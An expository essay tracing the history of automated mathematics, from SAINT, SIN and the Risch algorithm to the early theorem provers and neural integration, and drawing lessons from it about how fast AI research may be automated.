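# What the history of automated mathematics suggests about the speed of AI research automation

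## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Automated mathematics is the use of computer programs to manipulate formulas and to find and check proofs. The idea is older than the computer. Leibniz sketched a calculus of reasoning in 1666, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues. In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed writing all of mathematics in one formal system and proving every theorem inside it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of this sort that is rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

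Working programs appeared in the 1950s. Martin Davis programmed a computer to decide whether statements about adding whole numbers were true. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) calls this arguably the first time a machine verified logical statements. Shortly afterwards, *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. Many people count it as the first AI program. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) picks out two later landmarks. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, using a computer to check a huge number of cases. In 1996 the program EQP settled a question about Robbins algebras, a kind of abstract algebra, that had been open since the 1930s.

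In November 2026, a mathematician and Anthropic's model Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis, which set off an argument about whether AI research could advance in a similar way. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), argued that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he said includes making better AI. Two days after the proof came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a similar avalanche of advances could conceivably reach pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, as soon as 2027.

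Both men draw conclusions about AI research from mathematics, so far mostly from one remarkable year. But machines have worked at mathematics since the 1950s. What can we learn from that whole record about how fast AI will automate exact research, the kind whose results a machine can check?

### What "speed" can mean

People who say that AI will automate research "fast" often mean that the first success will come soon. The date of a first success is the easiest measure of speed to record, and it is what forecasters usually predict. A week before the Riemann proof, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected one around 2035. But that date is a poor guide to what comes next, because a program may prove one famous theorem after months of effort and still be no use to an ordinary mathematician.

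Time per result is a different quantity. OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and took 17 hours to verify it in Lean, a widely used proof-checking system. A blog post, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), estimates that the same job would take 132,800 person-hours by hand, or 800 hours a page. That estimate rests on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times the effort of a page of an undergraduate textbook. The comparison also sets person-hours against elapsed hours on however many machines OpenAI used. The ratio is nearly 8,000 to 1, so even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the job would still have gone 78 times faster.

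Neither number is the overall research speed-up, which is how many times faster a whole field progresses with AI help than without it. Suppose that writing formal proofs takes up a tenth of a project's time and AI makes that work instantaneous. The project then finishes only 1.11 times as fast. Rates of progress for whole fields are hard to find. The nearest measure in AI research is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its own models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Because this compares two periods rather than progress with and without AI help, more computing power or better data could explain part of the change.

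### Search as a tree

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes proving as a search for a path from known facts to the statement one wants to prove. The possible paths form a tree with the problem at its root. Each branch is a step that the rules allow, such as applying a known theorem or rewriting one side of an equation, and leads to a new situation with branches of its own. The average number of branches at each point is the branching factor, *b*, and the number of steps a solution needs is the depth, *d*. The search space is all the sequences of steps that a program could try, and it contains b^d sequences of length *d*.

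A search with 10 choices at each of 10 steps has 10^10, or 10 billion, possible paths. A program that tried a million paths a second would try them all in under three hours. With 20 steps, it would need about three million years.

Now suppose a new method rules out half of the choices at every step. The 10-step problem shrinks to 5^10 paths, about 9.8 million, which is roughly a thousandth of the work. A computer 1,000 times faster would do equally well on that problem, but it would help much less than the new method on longer ones. In the time the old computer took to search 10 steps deep, the faster one would reach only 13, because 10^13 is 1,000 times 10^10. If computers doubled in speed every two years, gaining those three steps would take about twenty years. The speedup from halving the choices doubles with each step added to the proof.

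| Steps in the proof | Paths with 10 choices per step | Paths with 5 choices per step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,125 | 32 times |
| 10 | 10 billion | 9.8 million | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 95 trillion | about 1 million times |

Shortening the proof also reduces the search. If the program has a library of 1,000 theorems, each of which replaces five small steps, the 10-step proof becomes a 2-step proof with 1,000 choices at each step. The program then has a million paths to search instead of 10 billion. But every added theorem is one more choice at each step, and with 100,000 theorems the 2-step search is back to 10 billion paths.

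The formula b^d simplifies real mathematics. The number of choices varies from step to step, different paths can meet, and most theorems have more than one proof. Sometimes the choices are unlimited. A geometry proof, for example, may need a new point that the problem doesn't mention, and that point could lie anywhere. The growth is still real, and Ju and Dong identify it as the bottleneck that held back most of the early symbolic methods.

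A heuristic is a rule about which steps to try first, with no guarantee that they will work. One example is "Start with the theorems whose conclusion looks like the goal." The abstract of *The Logic Theory Machine* contrasts heuristics, modelled on how people solve problems, with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran. A good heuristic has the same effect as a smaller *b*, while a bad one can keep a program searching the wrong part of the tree indefinitely.

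A decision procedure is an algorithm guaranteed to end with a correct yes or no for every problem of a given kind. Davis's program was one, for statements such as "every whole number is either even or odd". Another is the truth table, which checks every combination of values to settle whether a formula built from true-or-false variables always holds. A decision procedure can still take many steps, since a truth table for 30 variables has more than a billion rows. Some decision procedures replace search with calculation. This happened in symbolic integration (finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula), which an early program, SAINT, had treated as a search.

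A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof on its own, given the axioms and the statement to prove. EQP, which settled the Robbins question, is one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide in general whether a statement follows from a set of axioms. As Jiang and colleagues explain, a general prover can at best guarantee that its search will end if the statement does follow. If it does not, the search may run forever. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports a remark by the mathematician Minhyong Kim about such limits: "The practicing mathematician hardly ever worries about Gödel." For provers, too, the size of the search tree usually becomes a problem long before undecidability does.

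### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Proofs are also harder to find than to check. Finding a proof may require exploring b^d paths, while checking one means following a single path and asking at each step whether a rule allows it. The 10-step problem takes 10 checks, but the search could cover as many as 10 billion paths. Each extra step adds one check and multiplies the search by ten. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted even this 17-million-line proof in under 28 minutes, and another took less than four.

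Proofs are not always easy to check. A single step can involve a vast computation, as in Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which started a long debate about whether an argument that no human can check in full counts as a proof. Journal proofs also leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in, and somebody has to write these out before a machine can check the proof.

That work happens in a proof assistant, software in which people or programs write a proof in a formal language and the machine checks every step. Lean is the best-known one today. A complete Lean proof can be as short as `example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`, where `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. Proof assistants also automate many routine steps, and some of this automation may have bugs. Such bugs do little harm, because a proof counts only if it passes the kernel, the small part of the system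 that checks proofs and that users have to trust. If faulty automation produced a "proof" that 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would reject it.

Formalisation is the rewriting of a statement or proof in the language of a proof assistant. In Lean, "There are infinitely many primes" becomes `∀ n, ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p`, which means that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* at least as large as *n*. If someone left out `n ≤ p` by mistake, the statement would claim only that a prime exists, which is trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. A checked proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to judge whether it is the statement that people meant. Jiang and colleagues put this gap at the centre of their survey. When volunteers certified the Riemann proof, the first of the four criteria in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification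 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was that the statement was right. The volunteers could rely on a definition that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalised mathematics.

A verifier is any automatic test that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Lean's kernel is a verifier, and so is a set of tests that runs a new sorting program on a thousand lists. The kernel is a much stronger test because a proof that passes it holds for every case its statement covers, while a faulty sorting program can pass all thousand tests and fail on the next list.

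Verifiers help automation by making unreliable guessers useful. If a program proposes a thousand proofs and 999 are wrong, the kernel can identify the correct one with little computation. The results can also serve as training feedback for a program that learns. But somebody has to be able to write the verifier. Ju and Dong make this point about systems that find new mathematical objects by improving computer programs through trial and error. They say these systems do very well where a well-defined scoring function exists, but do not address the building of general theories, for which nobody has such a function.

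### What six cases can support

The record contains six main cases: symbolic integration, general theorem provers, SAT solvers (programs that decide whether any choice of values makes a formula of true-or-false variables true), proof assistants, neural networks that guide proof search, and the AI agents of 2026. Six is a small number to generalize from. Suppose all six had followed the same pattern, such as a long stall and then a jump. Even if they were a random sample, and 39% of all cases broke the pattern, all six would still follow it about one time in twenty.

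These cases are also far from a random sample. People remember them because they became famous, and histories seldom include programs that led nowhere. Jiang and colleagues say their own selection of dated cases gives no field-wide estimate of success. The choice of problems can introduce a similar bias. Yudkowsky grants that until recently one could ask whether the famous problems AI solved were the ones that happened to be easy for it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Naming the test beforehand is the right remedy for this bias, but it has been done for very few problems so far.

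The technology has also changed. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) traces a path from explicit formal logic, through proof assistants, to proofs that neural networks write and people or programs check. A twenty-year stall among programs with hand-written rules is therefore weak evidence about whether neural networks will stall, or for how long.

A further objection is that mathematics is more than proving theorems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by a working mathematician, argues that the main purpose of mathematics is to discover significant truths and understand how they connect. This seems right. The history of automated mathematics is mostly about the part of mathematics that a machine can check, so it bears most directly on the parts of AI research that a machine can check too.

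The cases are more useful for testing claims about causes. Somebody who believes that faster hardware alone will carry the automation of research can look at SAT solvers, where it is possible to separate the contribution of better machines from that of better algorithms. And b^d applies to a program of 1956 as much as to an agent of 2026, so the reasons for a stall probably carry over better than its length does. Four questions make the cases comparable:

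1. How large was the search space? This depends on the number of choices at each step and the number of steps in a typical solution.
2. What cut it down? It could have been a better heuristic, a decision procedure or a library that shortened the path. Faster machines leave the space as large as it was and let a program cover more of it.
3. What stalled? Sometimes the programs stopped solving harder problems, and sometimes they went on working but needed more expert labour than anyone would pay for.
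4. What ended the stall, and how long did it take to arrive?

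## Symbolic integration: from search to a decision procedure

Symbolic integration reverses differentiation, which turns a formula into one for its rate of change. A computer can differentiate by rote, but it can't integrate that way.

To differentiate, a program needs the derivatives of a few basic functions and a rule for each way of combining them. For x·sin x it applies the product rule and gets sin x + x·cos x. A longer formula takes more steps, but exactly one rule applies to each symbol, so the program never has to choose. Integration has a rule for sums but no rule that always works for products. The formula x·exp(x^2), where exp(x^2) means e raised to the power x^2, has the integral exp(x^2)/2. The simpler-looking exp(x^2) has no integral that can be written with the usual functions.

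Calculus students therefore learn a stock of tricks, such as substituting a new variable. Each trick replaces the integral with another one, which may be easier or harder, and the possible sequences of tricks form a search tree. Checking an answer usually takes one differentiation. Integrals, like mathematical proofs, are thus harder to find than to check, and integration attracted early writers of search programs.

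### SAINT and its small tree

Slagle's *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (1961) described SAINT (Symbolic Automatic INTegrator), which he wrote for his doctorate at MIT under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. According to MIT's lecture *The Spirit Of The Undertaking*, SAINT had a table of 26 standard integrals, 8 algorithmic transformations and 10 heuristic ones. The algorithmic transformations, such as splitting the integral of a sum into separate integrals, never make the problem worse. The heuristic transformations, mostly substitutions, may not lead to a solution.

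SAINT first applied every safe transformation it could and looked up the results in the table. If any integrals remained unsolved, it picked the subproblem it rated simplest, based on how deeply the functions were nested, tried a heuristic transformation on it and repeated the process. It recorded this work in a goal tree with two kinds of branching. If a sum split into three integrals, SAINT had to solve all three, but if three different substitutions were possible, it needed only one that worked.

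The lecture follows SAINT through the integral of x^4/(1 − x^2)^(5/2):

1. The term 1 − x^2 suggests the substitution x = sin y, which leaves the integral of sin^4 y / cos^4 y.
2. There are now three ways on. The program can rewrite the fraction as tan^4 y, rewrite it as 1/cot^4 y, or substitute z = tan(y/2). The last of these produces the fraction 32z^4/((1 + z^2)(1 − z^2)^4), which is much worse than what it replaces.
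3. Along the first route, the substitution z = tan y gives z^4/(1 + z^2).
4. Long division turns this into z^2 − 1 + 1/(1 + z^2), a sum of three easy integrals, and SAINT must solve all of them.
5. The pieces are z^3/3, −z and arctan z. Putting x back gives arcsin x − tan(arcsin x) + tan^3(arcsin x)/3.

Slagle reported in a journal article that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's freshman calculus finals, in about two minutes each on an IBM 7090. It also solved all 32 problems that Slagle chose himself, for a total of 84 out of 86, in an average of 2.4 minutes. He rated the program about level with a good college freshman.

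Slagle also measured the search trees, which were small. The MIT lecture gives his averages for the 84 solved problems: 5.3 subgoals, of which 1.25 went unused, and a depth of 3.0. A solution path contained on average less than one heuristic step. Randall Davis (2019), in *Problem Solving Strategies and Methods*, calls it an inconvenient truth that only about one rule applied to a typical expression. In the formula b^d, *b* was close to 1, so the tree was nearly a straight line.

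So the program did little searching, even though it became a textbook example of search. This was partly because Slagle's rules proposed few useless steps, and partly because examiners set integrals that can be solved with the techniques they have taught. If 5.3 subgoals took 144 seconds, each took about 27 seconds, so the time must have gone into the algebra of each step.

### SIN and the hundredfold speed-up that was threefold

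*Symbolic Integration* (Moses, 1967), another thesis supervised by Minsky, set out to model an expert, whereas Slagle had modelled a freshman. Moses's program, SIN (Symbolic INtegrator), was meant to recognise the kind of integral and go straight to the right method.

It worked in three stages. The first, "derivative divides", looked for a part of the formula whose derivative also appeared as a factor, up to a constant. In x·exp(x^2), the inner part x^2 has derivative 2x, which matches the factor x apart from the 2, so the answer is exp(x^2)/2. This stage alone solved 45 of SAINT's 86 problems, in 0.6 seconds on average. Moses thought that many fields have one quick method for most of their ordinary problems, and that too few AI programs used this fact.

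The second stage had eleven specialised methods and a routine called FORM that chose among them using local clues. If FORM found sin x, it called the method for trigonometric functions. That method first checked whether it applied, and for an integrand such as sin x·exp(x) it returned FALSE so that FORM could try another method. Only two of the 86 problems reached the third stage, which used slower, more general methods. One was cos √x, on which SAINT had failed. Substituting y = √x turns it into 2y·cos y, which integration by parts solves.

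Moses also had a tool that SAINT lacked, a package by other researchers that could integrate fractions of polynomials. In the integral of cot^4 x, for example, the substitution y = tan x gives 1/(y^4(1 + y^2)). SAINT could not integrate this, so it needed a second substitution, y = cot x, as an alternative branch. SIN could integrate it and did not need the second substitution. A reliable method for one class of problems thus reduced the search needed for problems that could be turned into that class.

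SIN solved all 86 problems in an average of 2.4 seconds each, compared with 144 for SAINT. Excluding the time SIN spent switching to the separate package, its average was 1.3 seconds. By the published figures, SIN was 60 to 110 times as fast as SAINT, which was only six years older.

Moses called this comparison deceptive. SAINT ran mostly through an interpreter, which translates a program while it runs, and SIN was mostly compiled, or translated beforehand. When Moses ran SIN through an interpreter on some of the easier problems, it was 15 times slower, and compiling is usually estimated to make programs 20 to 30 times faster. SIN also ran on a newer IBM machine that was about 40% faster. Dividing the factor of 110 by 1.4 and by 20 to 30 leaves roughly three or four, and Moses estimated that SIN would be about three times as fast as SAINT under equal conditions.

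The correction matters because most claims about speed in this field compare two published times. Such a ratio combines the effects of the new idea, the new machine and better-engineered code, and here compiling the code accounted for most of the gain. Moses also explained that SIN's much better way of choosing steps saved little time because both programs spent most of their time simplifying algebra, which SIN did no faster than SAINT. On the problem that took SAINT longest, SAINT went through nine subgoals in 18 minutes and SIN went through one in nine seconds, but skipping eight subgoals accounted for only a modest part of the difference. The better analysis did let SIN solve both problems that SAINT had failed to solve.

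Someone also had to build this expertise into SIN. The physicist Harold McIntosh had used a printed table to work out eleven integrals for a paper. SIN eventually solved all eleven and exposed small errors in his answers, but only after Moses had rewritten one method and added another to get the answers in the form McIntosh wanted. Moses favored built-in knowledge in what became a long argument with advocates of general methods and learning.

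### Liouville, Risch and the end of guessing

Unlike SAINT, SIN also had a decision procedure for a limited class of integrals, so it could establish that exp(x^2) has no integral in closed form. The theory behind this was more than a century old. The survey *Symbolic integration: the stormy decade* describes three lines of work in the 1960s. AI research produced SAINT and, in large part, SIN; people building algebra software returned to a method of Charles Hermite's for fractions of polynomials; and mathematicians asked whether a complete algorithm was possible.

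A "formula" here means an elementary function. *Symbolic Integration Tutorial* (Bronstein, 1998) defines this as a function built from fractions of polynomials using finitely many logarithms, exponentials, and algebraic numbers or functions, such as roots. Sines and cosines are included because they can be written with complex exponentials. The task is to decide in finitely many steps whether an elementary function has an elementary integral, and to compute it if so. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1916 that there was reason to suppose "no such method can be given".

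Joseph Liouville had already proved the theorem that makes a method possible. Suppose a function *f* has an elementary integral. Then that integral must have the form

v + c₁·log u₁ + … + cₖ·log uₖ

where the *c*s are constants and *v* and the *u*s use only functions that already occur in *f*, apart perhaps from new constants. No exponential or root can turn up in the answer unless it was there at the start, and new logarithms can appear only as separate terms with constant coefficients. An infinite range of possible answers thus shrinks to a single template.

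The theorem settles the case of exp(x^2). Write *t* for exp(x^2), so that the derivative of *t* is 2x·t. For an integrand that is a single exponential like this one, Liouville's theorem implies that any elementary integral must be a·t, where *a* is a fraction of polynomials in x. Differentiating a·t gives (a′ + 2xa)·t, where a′ is the derivative of *a*. For this to equal *t*, we need

a′ + 2xa = 1.

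If *a* is a polynomial whose highest power is x^n, then 2xa contains x^(n+1), and a′ has no power that high to cancel it, so the left side can't be 1. If *a* has a denominator, then *a* becomes infinite at some point, real or complex, and a′ becomes infinite there even faster, so 2xa can't cancel it. No *a* works, so exp(x^2) has no elementary integral. For x·exp(x^2), the same steps give a′ + 2xa = x, which a = 1/2 solves.

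Robert Risch turned this kind of argument into a general algorithm in a series of papers around 1969 and 1970. The algorithm first builds up the integrand in levels. For log(1 + exp(x^2)), the levels are x, t = exp(x^2) and s = log(1 + t). Each level after x adds one logarithm, exponential or root, whose derivative involves only that level and the ones below it. The algorithm treats the integrand as a fraction of polynomials in the top symbol, with coefficients from the lower levels. It works out which part of the integral is a fraction and which logarithms must appear. This leaves problems in the level below, often equations like a′ + 2xa = 1. If one of these has no solution, that proves the integral is not elementary. The bottom level contains only fractions of polynomials in x, which always have elementary integrals.

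This procedure never has to try a substitution and back out of it. Many of its calculations are long, but each follows from the one before. Nine years earlier, integration had been a search, though one with few branches.

Risch's method also gives a stronger answer than SAINT. When SAINT failed, nobody learned whether the integral was impossible or the rules were too weak. According to the MIT lecture, however, Risch's method needs a special representation of formulas, takes a lot of computation, and works in a way that users can't follow.

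### What Richardson proved impossible

Around the time Moses was finishing SIN, Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide integrability for a certain class of functions. The proof, which Moses sketches in an appendix, shows why this result is consistent with Risch's despite appearing to contradict it.

Richardson constructed a family of functions M(y, x), one for each whole number *y*. For a given *y*, the function is either zero for every x or equal to 1 on some stretch of the x-axis. No algorithm can tell which for every *y*, because that would amount to deciding whether equations of a certain type have whole-number solutions, which mathematicians already knew to be undecidable. If M is always zero, then M multiplied by exp(x^2) is also zero and has an elementary integral. If M equals 1 on some stretch, the product there is exp(x^2), which has no elementary integral. A program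 that could always decide whether a function has an elementary integral could therefore also decide whether M is zero, which is impossible.

The difficulty is recognising when an expression equals zero, and it arises before any integration begins. The functions M also need the absolute value of x and the constant π, which makes sin(πx) equal zero exactly when x is a whole number. Moses reports an argument by the mathematician Bobby Caviness that one or other of these was responsible for the result.

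Risch avoids both. His algorithm treats functions as algebraic objects defined by their derivatives. In that setting the square root of x^2 is either x or −x, and no function switches between them at zero. He also assumes that one can tell whether a constant is zero. *Integration in finite terms and exponentially algebraic functions* (2025) still states his result with such an assumption.

According to the FriCAS developers, who maintain one of the most complete implementations, nobody knows how to find the constants an integral needs without extra assumptions. FriCAS relies on Schanuel's conjecture, a general statement about how exponentials and logarithms of numbers can be related. So the problem is decidable for elementary functions with well-behaved constants, but not for real functions with absolute values. Most integrals that a student or engineer meets are of the decidable kind.

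### An algorithm that nobody has finished programming

One might expect the story to end around 1975, with every algebra program running Risch's algorithm. In November 2000, Becker (2000), in *Integration algorithm*, a thread in an online newsgroup, asked whether the commercial system Maple had implemented all of it. Manuel Bronstein, the leading expert, replied the next day that it hadn't, not even for functions without roots. Nor had the rival systems Axiom and Mathematica. He gave an example that both Maple and Mathematica missed:

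x / √(x^4 + 10x^2 − 96x − 71)

Its integral is a single logarithm, although the polynomials inside it include powers up to x^8. Bronstein did credit Axiom with one advantage. It gave an error message whenever it reached an unprogrammed part of the algorithm, so returning an integral unevaluated without an error proved that no elementary answer existed. Twenty-one years later, in December 2021, two readers added to the thread that current versions of Mathematica and Maple could solve the example.

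Roots cause most of the difficulty. An ordinary fraction has a unique form in lowest terms, but √x/x and 1/√x are the same function, and there is no equally obvious rule for which form an algorithm should use. Bronstein's tutorial explains that the algorithm therefore first has to construct a suitable set of building blocks for the roots, which can take more computation than the rest of the reduction. Roots combined with exponentials or logarithms are harder still.

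FriCAS is a free descendant of Axiom. Its developers say that the part for functions without roots should be complete, after a 2014 rewrite closed the last gaps they knew of. A large part of the algorithm for roots is still missing. For example, one central routine handles only integrands with a single root or with nothing except roots. Wolfram's *New Methods for Computing Algebraic Integrals* (2021) describes a similar split in Mathematica, with near-complete coverage of the case without roots and newer special methods for the rest. SciML's Julia package (2025) implements the algorithms in Bronstein's book and falls back on a collection of rules, and its documentation says that the Risch part does not handle square roots. MathWorld's *Risch Algorithm*, an encyclopedia entry that cites work from 2026, states that no computer algebra system implements the whole algorithm.

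After more than half a century, the Risch algorithm is still only partly implemented. The missing parts are programs that nobody has written, so faster computers haven't helped. Larger search spaces can't explain the delay, because the algorithm doesn't search. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) put the complete description at more than 100 pages, and very few people know the material well enough to program the hard cases. Demand is probably also low, because methods that need less computation handle most of the integrals that users type in.

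Those faster methods descend from SIN. Desmond notes in *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026) that most commercial and general-purpose systems first try a shortcut called the Risch–Norman algorithm. It guesses a template for the answer, differentiates it and solves for the unknown coefficients. SIN's third stage already used a similar method, based on Liouville's theorem.

Rubi (short for rule-based integration) takes the other half of Moses's approach, recognising the type of problem, as far as any system has. It consists of about 6,700 pattern-matching rules arranged in a decision tree and does not use the Risch algorithm. Its developers' own test suite has 72,401 integrals, mostly from textbooks and reference works, and Rubi fails on 134, or about one in 540. That is an excellent record on the sort of integral people write down, but Desmond's experiments show that Rubi does much worse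 on other integrals.

### Machine learning, and a return to search

Lample and Charton, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, tried to integrate functions without rules or theory. They treated integration as translation, with a network that takes a function as a string of symbols and outputs its integral as another string. The network was a transformer, the type that also underlies today's language models. It had six layers, which is small by later standards.

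"Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics" (Lample and Charton, 2019) trained a neural network on integrals with known answers. It produced 40 million of these by generating random formulas and differentiating them, which always works and is fast. Each derivative became a problem, and the original formula became its answer. Derivatives are usually longer than the original formulas, so the problems averaged about 70 symbols and the answers about 21. To offset this bias, the paper added 20 million pairs from integration by parts, where the answers tend to be longer than the problems, and another 20 million that an existing algebra system had solved. It reported that the network outperformed Mathematica and Matlab.

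*A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) lists weaknesses in the comparison. The results did not separate the algebra systems' timeouts from wrong answers, which only the network should produce. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the data contained hardly any pairs in which problem and answer had about the same length. More seriously, a separate analysis found that up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training example only in a constant or a sign, so a high score could come largely from recalling near-copies. Lample and Charton had themselves found that a network trained on one type of generated data did worse on another.

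The network may still have learned something about integration, but nobody could tell from the headline result how well it would do on integrals from elsewhere. Unlike the algorithm, it also couldn't determine that a function has no elementary integral. It had trained only on functions that have one, so it would produce a candidate for exp(x^2) as readily as for x·exp(x^2). Differentiating the candidate can catch such mistakes, but Shafiq and colleagues caution that this check depends on good simplification software. The check requires deciding whether the difference between two formulas is zero, which is the problem behind Richardson's theorem.

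Most later research has used learning to guide the exact algorithms and left the final answer to them. Shafiq and colleagues, who reviewed 76 studies from 2010 to 2025, explain that people use computer algebra because its answers are exact, while even an excellent network is sometimes wrong. Maple has 12 integration methods and tries them in a fixed order until one succeeds. Researchers trained networks to predict which method would give the shortest answer, and later to predict whether a method would apply at all. Maple had hand-written tests of applicability for only four of the 12 methods, and the learned tests were more accurate. These networks learned from examples to do the job that FORM did in SIN. Another group trained a network on two million pairs of functions and applicable rules and used it to choose steps in SymPy, a free algebra system. It needed a sixth as many steps, and the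 software rejected any rule that didn't apply, so a bad suggestion couldn't produce a wrong answer.

The same idea works elsewhere in computer algebra. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition solves systems of polynomial equations and inequalities by cutting space into cells. Somebody has to choose the order in which it handles the variables, and in one small example one order produces 13 cells and the other 89. In 2014 researchers trained a simple model to choose among three hand-made rules for picking the order in problems with three variables, and it beat any single rule. Here too the data had a flaw, since one of the six possible orders was best far more often than the others, so a model could do well partly by favouring it.

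Generating the answer directly is riskier when the answer is hard to check. A group trained transformers to produce Gröbner bases, which are simplified versions of systems of polynomial equations. It is easy to check that the output is a Gröbner basis, but not that it belongs to the system the user started with. Shafiq and colleagues say the second check needs new research. Integration is unusual in that its answers are so easy to check.

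Desmond's method relies on derivatives being easy to compute. His program lists every formula up to a certain size, differentiates each one and stores the results. To integrate a function, it looks the function up among the stored derivatives and reads off the formula it came from. To recognise the same function in different notation, the program evaluates it at 60 random points and compares the numbers. This is exhaustive search with no heuristics, which b^d growth makes infeasible for long problems. With one set of operations, there were about 223,000 distinct formulas of up to eight symbols and about 1.45 million of up to nine, so one more symbol multiplied the catalogue by more than six. Removing duplicates from the 56 million raw candidates for nine symbols took several days on tens of processor cores. If the catalogue kept growing at the same rate, it would hold about a million billion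 formulas of up to 20 symbols.

Within its limits, the catalogue is a good test of other programs because it contains integrals that no textbook author thought of. Desmond ran 49,538 of them through SymPy and Mathematica, and each solved about 95% on the first attempt. After longer runs with other settings, there were still 232 that neither had solved. Rubi solved none of these, while FriCAS, which has a more complete implementation of the Risch algorithm, solved 218. Most of these failures therefore came from gaps in the programming, because a fuller implementation of the 1970 algorithm could find the answers.

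Across all the sets of operations that Desmond tested, three integrals defeated every one of six systems. The plainest of them is the integral of

((2x + 1)·exp(x) + 1) / (2√(x + exp(−x)))

and the answer is exp(x)·√(x + exp(−x)), which anyone can confirm with the product rule. All three combine a square root with exponentials or with x^x, the sort of mixture where FriCAS's developers list missing routines. The brute-force method won here on formulas of at most nine symbols. On Rubi's own test suite it could solve only 184 of the 72,401 problems, because most of the answers are too long for the catalogue or use other functions.

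Desmond adds that these three answers are not deep, and that modern language models can find them too. Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, built a system around that ability. A language model proposes an integral, and an algebra system differentiates it and compares the result with the original, numerically and symbolically. If the check fails, the model receives the error and either tries again or suggests a rewritten version of the problem, which the algebra system also checks before use. In one example, the first answer had the wrong sign and the second attempt corrected it.

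They tested the system on about 1,500 integrals, chosen as the hardest in existing benchmarks and advanced collections. The best models solved many at the first attempt. Feedback and rewriting each added verified solutions, and rewriting helped the weaker models more. One attempt at each of 100 integrals cost about $56 with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Pro and under $2 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. The full loop cost about $170 and $11, respectively.

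The loop resembles SAINT's procedure of proposing a step, testing it and trying another, but it has a far better source of proposals. A verified answer is certain, but as with SAINT, when every attempt fails, the user still doesn't know whether the integral has a formula. Only the decision procedure can prove that it has none, and the code for many integrals with roots still hasn't been written.

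## General theorem provers, 1956 to today

Unlike integration, theorem proving in general has no decision procedure, so general provers still have to search for proofs. Most progress on them has come from finding ways to reduce that search.

### The Logic Theorist and Wang's programs

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw tested their Logic Theorist on *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Its early chapters prove statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The program tried the first 52 of these theorems and proved 38. It worked backwards from a theorem, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem of matching form, or for an intermediate statement from which the theorem would follow. Most of the 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove that "not (P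 or Q)" implies "not P".

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote programs for the same book at an IBM laboratory, and he described them in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). His first program had nothing to guess. It wrote a statement as two lists with an arrow between them, meaning that if everything on the left is true, at least one item on the right is true. Fixed rules then removed the connectives one at a time. The 12-minute theorem goes like this:

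1. The program starts from: not (P or Q) → not P.
2. Moving a negated item across the arrow removes its "not", which gives: → not P, P or Q.
3. Doing the same with "not P" gives: P → P or Q.
4. An "or" on the right splits into two items, which gives: P → P, Q.
5. P is now on both sides, so the theorem holds.

Every rule removes a connective, so the process always ends. If a line has no connectives left and no letter appears on both sides, that line supplies a counterexample. Like the truth table, this is a decision procedure, but it also produces a proof.

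The program proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters in 37 minutes, of which about three were computing and the rest input and printing. It proved the 52 theorems that had been tried on the Logic Theorist in under half a minute of computing. The two programs ran on different machines, so the ratio of their times reflects differences in both machine and method, as it did for SAINT and SIN. The 14 theorems that the Logic Theorist failed to prove are better evidence that the method had improved.

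Newell, Shaw and Simon had considered and rejected systematic procedures. They objected that truth tables don't give a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense, and estimated that an automatic way of producing such proofs would need thousands of years for the theorem above. Wang's program took less than a quarter of a second. He wrote that there was "no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife", and that the Logic Theorist hadn't even killed the chicken. This was a little unfair, since Newell and Simon also wanted to model how people find proofs, which Wang didn't attempt. Martin Davis (2011) points out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* that Wang's program took only the book's statements as input and ignored its proofs.

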